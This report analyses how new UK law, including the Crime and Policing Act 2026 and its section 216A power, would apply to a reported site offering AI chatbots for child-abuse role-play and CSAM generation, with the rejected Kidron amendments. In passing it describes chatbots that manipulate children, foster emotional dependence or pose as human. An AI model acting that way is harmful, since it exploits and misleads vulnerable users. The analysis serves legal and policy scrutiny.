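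Relevant services, including user-to-user pornography services, would use hash matching to find known CSAM, and relevant services would use other technology to detect previously unidentified abuse images. The second measure matters more for AI imagery, because hash matching cannot be expected to recognise a newly generated image. Services would also ban users who generate, share or upload child sexual exploitation and abuse content, and remove illegal content from children's recommended feeds. Providers that do not protect every account against contact from strangers would use highly effective age checks to identify the children who need that protection.

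Parliament has 40 days to consider the changes. If neither House objects, Ofcom may issue the codes, and the measures take effect 21 days later, so they cannot apply before January 2027. The measures could help a mainstream service that wants to keep abusive characters out of its library, but the operators of the reported site had apparently hidden the illegal section on purpose and were unlikely to install software to detect it. The measures for detecting CSAM apply to images, so they would also fail to identify a typed role-play.

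## The calls for explicit coverage of chatbots and what Parliament enacted

The Crime and Policing Act, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, gave ministers a power (section 216A) to extend the Online Safety Act to AI services by regulations. Parliament did not write chatbots into the Online Safety Act itself that year. The Crime and Policing Act also created two offences that fit parts of the reported site. Neither was in force in August 2026, and an owner based in China would be hard to prosecute under either.

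### What campaigners asked for

When the IWF publicised the site in September 2025, it called for AI regulation to require safety by design, so that developers would have to build in protection for children from the start. The NSPCC wanted a statutory duty of care, which would make AI developers legally responsible for protecting children from foreseeable harm. Other campaigners and some members of the House of Lords wanted the Online Safety Act to name chatbots, so that nobody would have to work out whether a particular service fitted one of its existing categories.

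These demands were aimed at different companies. Naming chatbots in the Online Safety Act would mainly affect whoever runs the service, here the site's operator. A duty of care on developers could also apply to the company that made the underlying model, even if it never dealt with the site's users. This matters here because an operator who deliberately hides an illegal section will probably ignore a new duty, while a model supplier may have a legitimate business to protect. But if the operator was running a freely downloadable model, its developer could no longer withdraw it or see how the site used it.

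Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, told MPs in late 2025 that she was worried about chatbots and would legislate if the Online Safety Act left gaps. The Crime and Policing Bill, already before Parliament, contained new offences on image generators and abuse websites but did not yet contain a power to regulate chatbots.

### Why ministers acted in February 2026

In February 2026 the government announced that it would make all AI chatbots comply with the Act's duties on illegal content. Accounts of the decision attribute it to the January scandal over sexual images made with Grok. The scandal involved a famous product, and the regulator had admitted that the law was inadequate.

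The IWF had pointed out a similar gap five months earlier. There is no evidence that its report prompted the February announcement, but it was one of several warnings ministers had received by then.

### How the new law would apply to the site

The table applies the three main measures to the facts that the IWF reported.

| Measure | In force? | Site's operator | Users | Model supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
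| Section 72: image generators | Not in August 2026 | Possibly, if the operator made or adapted the generator for CSAM | Not for chatting; possibly for writing a character | Only if the supplier made or adapted the model for CSAM |
| Section 77: facilitating abuse online | Not in August 2026 | Fits the conduct, but not a foreign owner acting abroad | Possibly, for sharing characters | Only if the supplier intended to facilitate abuse |
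| Section 216A: power to extend the Online Safety Act | Yes, but it imposes no duties by itself | Yes, if regulations cover foreign sites | No | Possibly, if it runs the model as an online service |

### The image-generator offence

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt a "thing" for creating, or helping to create, child sexual abuse images. It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. The maximum sentence is five years. Sections 73 and 74 create matching offences in Northern Ireland and Scotland, although the Scottish offence does not cover drawings and other images that do not look like photographs.

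The government has mostly described this as a ban on AI models that offenders have trained to produce abuse imagery, but the text is wider, because a "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. A website with an image generator could therefore be covered even if its operator had not altered the model, provided they had made or adapted the service for creating CSAM. The characters' descriptions and the illegal pictures beside them would help to show that purpose. But the IWF could not test the generator, so a prosecutor would need evidence of what it produced or how the operator had set it up.

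An ordinary user of the site would not possess the generator just by typing requests into it, though making an illegal image was already a crime. A user who wrote a character might face more legal risk. If the site passed the character's description to the image model, a prosecutor could argue that the description was information made to help create illegal images. No court has considered this argument, and it would not apply to a character that only produced text.

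A supplier of a general-purpose image model would not normally commit the offence, since it did not make the model for CSAM. But the offence has no exemption for developers as such, and a company that adapted a model for that purpose and sold it to the site would commit it. The statement in the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" is therefore too broad.

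People charged with possession or supply have a defence if they can prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect that the item was such a generator. Hosting companies are exempt if they did not know that a customer had stored one with them and remove it promptly once they find out. Company directors and managers can be personally guilty if they consented to or connived in the company's offence.

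Section 72 also applies to what British nationals and UK companies do abroad. It does not apply in the same way to foreign owners, although a prosecutor might argue that offering a generator to people in England counts as conduct in England.

Section 75 makes a related change that applies to text, extending the existing offence of possessing a "paedophile manual" to advice on creating abuse images, including AI-generated ones. IWF analysts found forum users seeking technical help from mainstream chatbots, and the offence could cover such users if they saved an answer explaining how to make these images. Role-play is not advice, so section 75 would not normally cover the conversations on the reported site. Section 75 was also not in force in August.

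### The offence of facilitating abuse online

Section 77 fits the operator's conduct better. It applies to anyone who, intending to facilitate child sexual exploitation and abuse, provides or helps to maintain an internet service, moderates or controls access to its content, or facilitates the sharing of content there. The maximum sentence is ten years, compared with five for the image-generator offence. People who run abuse sites already face charges under the law on indecent images, but the government wanted an offence that reflected the seriousness of running one.

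The person must intend to facilitate abuse that would amount to an offence listed in Schedule 10. An operator who displayed illegal images and invited users to make more would struggle to deny that intention. If a site offered only written role-play, the prosecution would first have to identify a listed offence that the conversations helped somebody to commit. This could be difficult, because a fictional conversation with a chatbot has no child victim.

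Most suppliers also fall outside the offence because it requires intention. A company that provided a language model or server space without meaning to facilitate abuse would not commit it, even if the company had been careless. The offence could cover a user who shared characters on the site so that others could obtain illegal images, but not someone who only chatted.

The main obstacle is where the conduct took place. Under section 78 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, conduct outside the UK counts as this offence only if the person is a UK national, company or resident, or has become one by the time of the prosecution. For UK residents who are not nationals, the conduct must normally also be a crime where it happened. Section 77 would therefore not apply to the reported site's owner, however clear the intention, unless the owner had one of these connections or did part of the work in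 the UK. It would be more useful against a moderator or programmer in Britain who helped to run the site.

In any case, neither offence could apply to what the operator did in 2025, since criminal offences do not normally apply to conduct from before they came into force. Section 255 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers choose when most of the Act comes into force. The official text from August marked both offences as not yet in force. Ministers have brought other parts of the Act into force since then, so the offences may now be in force too.

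The Act's new pornography offences, for example, took effect on 6 November, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* (2026). One of them concerns images of sexualised minors and is easy to confuse with the law on AI CSAM, but the wording that ministers put to the Lords in April applied only to images of real people, including adults pretending to be under 16.

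Section 250, which did take effect in June, could affect companies of every kind. If a senior manager commits a crime while acting within their authority, the company commits it too. The crimes covered include the existing offences on indecent images. The section also applies to foreign companies, but generally not for conduct entirely outside the UK.

### What section 216A allows

Section 216A has been in force since Royal Assent. It lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from people using AI services to commit or facilitate "priority offences", the crimes the Act gives most weight. The section uses the term "AI service" rather than "chatbot", meaning any internet service that can generate AI content, even if that is only a small part of the service. It therefore covers image generators, and potentially an ordinary website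 with one AI feature.

Regulations could give these services the same duties as user-to-user services, including assessing the risk of illegal content and removing such content. The regulations could also require providers to report CSAM, and could give Ofcom powers to demand information and impose fines.

The section's definition of illegal AI-generated content matters most for a site like this one, because it drops the Online Safety Act's restriction to content that users post. Regulations could therefore cover illegal AI images that the operator posted or that the generator made for one person in private.

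The power in section 216A is less useful against written role-play, because it covers only illegal content. Ministers may amend the provisions of the Online Safety Act that mention bots, so they could specify whose state of mind counts when a chatbot produces text. They cannot use the power to create a new crime of acting out abuse with a chatbot.

Any regulations that cover foreign services must include a test of their links with the UK like the one already in the Act. If the reported site met that test, Ofcom would have clearer authority over its operator, but collecting a fine would be no easier. A company that supplied the site's model through its own online service could also have duties as the provider of an AI service, though the definition of an AI service would be harder to apply to a company that had only published a model for others to download.

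### The Kidron amendments

On 18 March 2026 the House of Lords backed tougher amendments proposed by Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who founded the children's charity 5Rights. Parliament later passed the Act without them. Some law firms have wrongly described the amendments as law, and another was still calling them a proposal in June, after the Act had passed.

The text is in a House of Lords list of amendments dated 15 April, titled *Crime and Policing Bill*. The main clause would have made it an offence to create, supply or make available a chatbot that produced illegal content. It would also have covered chatbots that showed under-18s harmful content, misled them into thinking they were talking to a human, or used manipulative design to keep them talking. Failing to assess or manage these risks would have been an offence too, with a maximum sentence of five years. A separate clause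 dealt with chatbots that promoted terrorism or violence.

The amendments would have let Ofcom seek court orders against a chatbot and let individuals ask a court to protect them from serious harm. Providers would have had a defence if they had taken reasonable steps, including a written risk assessment, and had given users a way to report problems. A separate defence would have covered testing a product's compliance.

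The advantage of this approach for the reported site was that a prosecutor would not have had to prove that the operator intended the chatbot to produce illegal content. But the clause used the Online Safety Act's definition of illegal content, which is limited to what users have posted. Unlike section 216A, the clause did not clearly remove that limit, so the operator might have relied on it.

The drafting had other weaknesses. A provider could have committed an offence if its chatbot showed a child content "detrimental to equality of treatment", which is a vague basis for a prison sentence. One passage on companion chatbots seems to be missing a "not". Read literally, it required providers to ensure that a chatbot suggested its relationship with the user "is or should be exclusive of other relationships", presumably the opposite of what its supporters wanted. Parliament could have corrected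 these faults without abandoning the idea.

The Commons rejected all six amendments and instead proposed requiring ministers to report progress towards regulations under section 216A. The list gives no reason for rejecting these or the other amendments for which the Commons offered an alternative. Baroness Kidron tabled a motion for the Lords to insist on the amendments. The Act, which received Royal Assent two weeks later, includes the reporting duty as section 249 but omits the chatbot offences.

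### Objections to the new power

Section 216A lets ministers rewrite much of an Act of Parliament by regulations, including its definitions and the list of services it covers. Both Houses must approve the regulations but normally cannot amend them. The argument for the power is that AI services change faster than Parliament can pass Acts. Ministers may use it only to deal with illegal content or priority offences, and they may not change the Act's definition of harm. Within those limits, they can decide almost everything about which services have duties and what those duties are.

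Another objection is that the regulations will complicate a law that providers already find hard to apply. A companion site might be a user-to-user service, a publisher of pornography and an AI service, with different duties for each. Ministers can reduce the overlap by bringing AI services into the existing categories, and they can exempt particular kinds of service. The regulations could make the Act simpler or harder to follow, depending on how they are drafted.

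For campaigners, the most serious objection is that section 216A covers only illegal content. A chatbot that encourages a child to depend on it emotionally may do harm without producing anything illegal, and ministers cannot use the section to regulate it for that reason alone. The Kidron amendments would have covered some of this behaviour. The government has responded by dealing with children's use of chatbots separately. That is reasonable, but it leaves out adults who use a chatbot for abusive role-play that breaks no existing law.

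### The position in December 2026

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that ministers had made regulations under section 216A or laid a draft before Parliament, so the February 2026 promise to cover all chatbots remained unfulfilled. Section 249 requires ministers to report on progress by 31 December unless they lay a draft first. It sets no deadline for the regulations, and ministers could comply by reporting that they had made little progress.

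Plans for children are more advanced. In June, *UK under-16s social media rules to reach into gaming and AI chatbots* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, was about to set out restrictions that would probably extend to chatbots. The government had consulted the public from March to May and received more than 116,000 responses, including 14,000 from children and young people. *The UK Government Asked 14,000 Children About AI. It Ignored Their Answer* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the main measure in the government's reply of 7 August was a ban on social media for under-16s from spring 2027. The government also plans to keep under-18s off sexualised chatbot services.

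Illingworth complains that the reply did not mention labels on AI-generated content, the most common request from young people at the government's events. Labels would have made little difference on the reported site, whose users knew they were talking to chatbots, but labels might help children elsewhere to recognise faked images.

Many children would notice new limits on chatbots. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published on 24 November, also reports that two thirds of adults use them and that both groups turn to them for companionship. But new duties may not quickly change what children see. The Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) records that, at a Lords hearing on 3 November, the chair cited an Ofcom report that had found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the Online Safety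 Act's child safety duties began.

Calls in November for chatbots to pass safety tests before release returned to the IWF's original demand for safety by design. Section 216A could partly meet these calls, since it allows duties on the design of AI services and on assessing the risk of illegal content, but it could not support a general test for emotional harm. Tests for CSAM would also have to wait until the defence for authorised testers is available.
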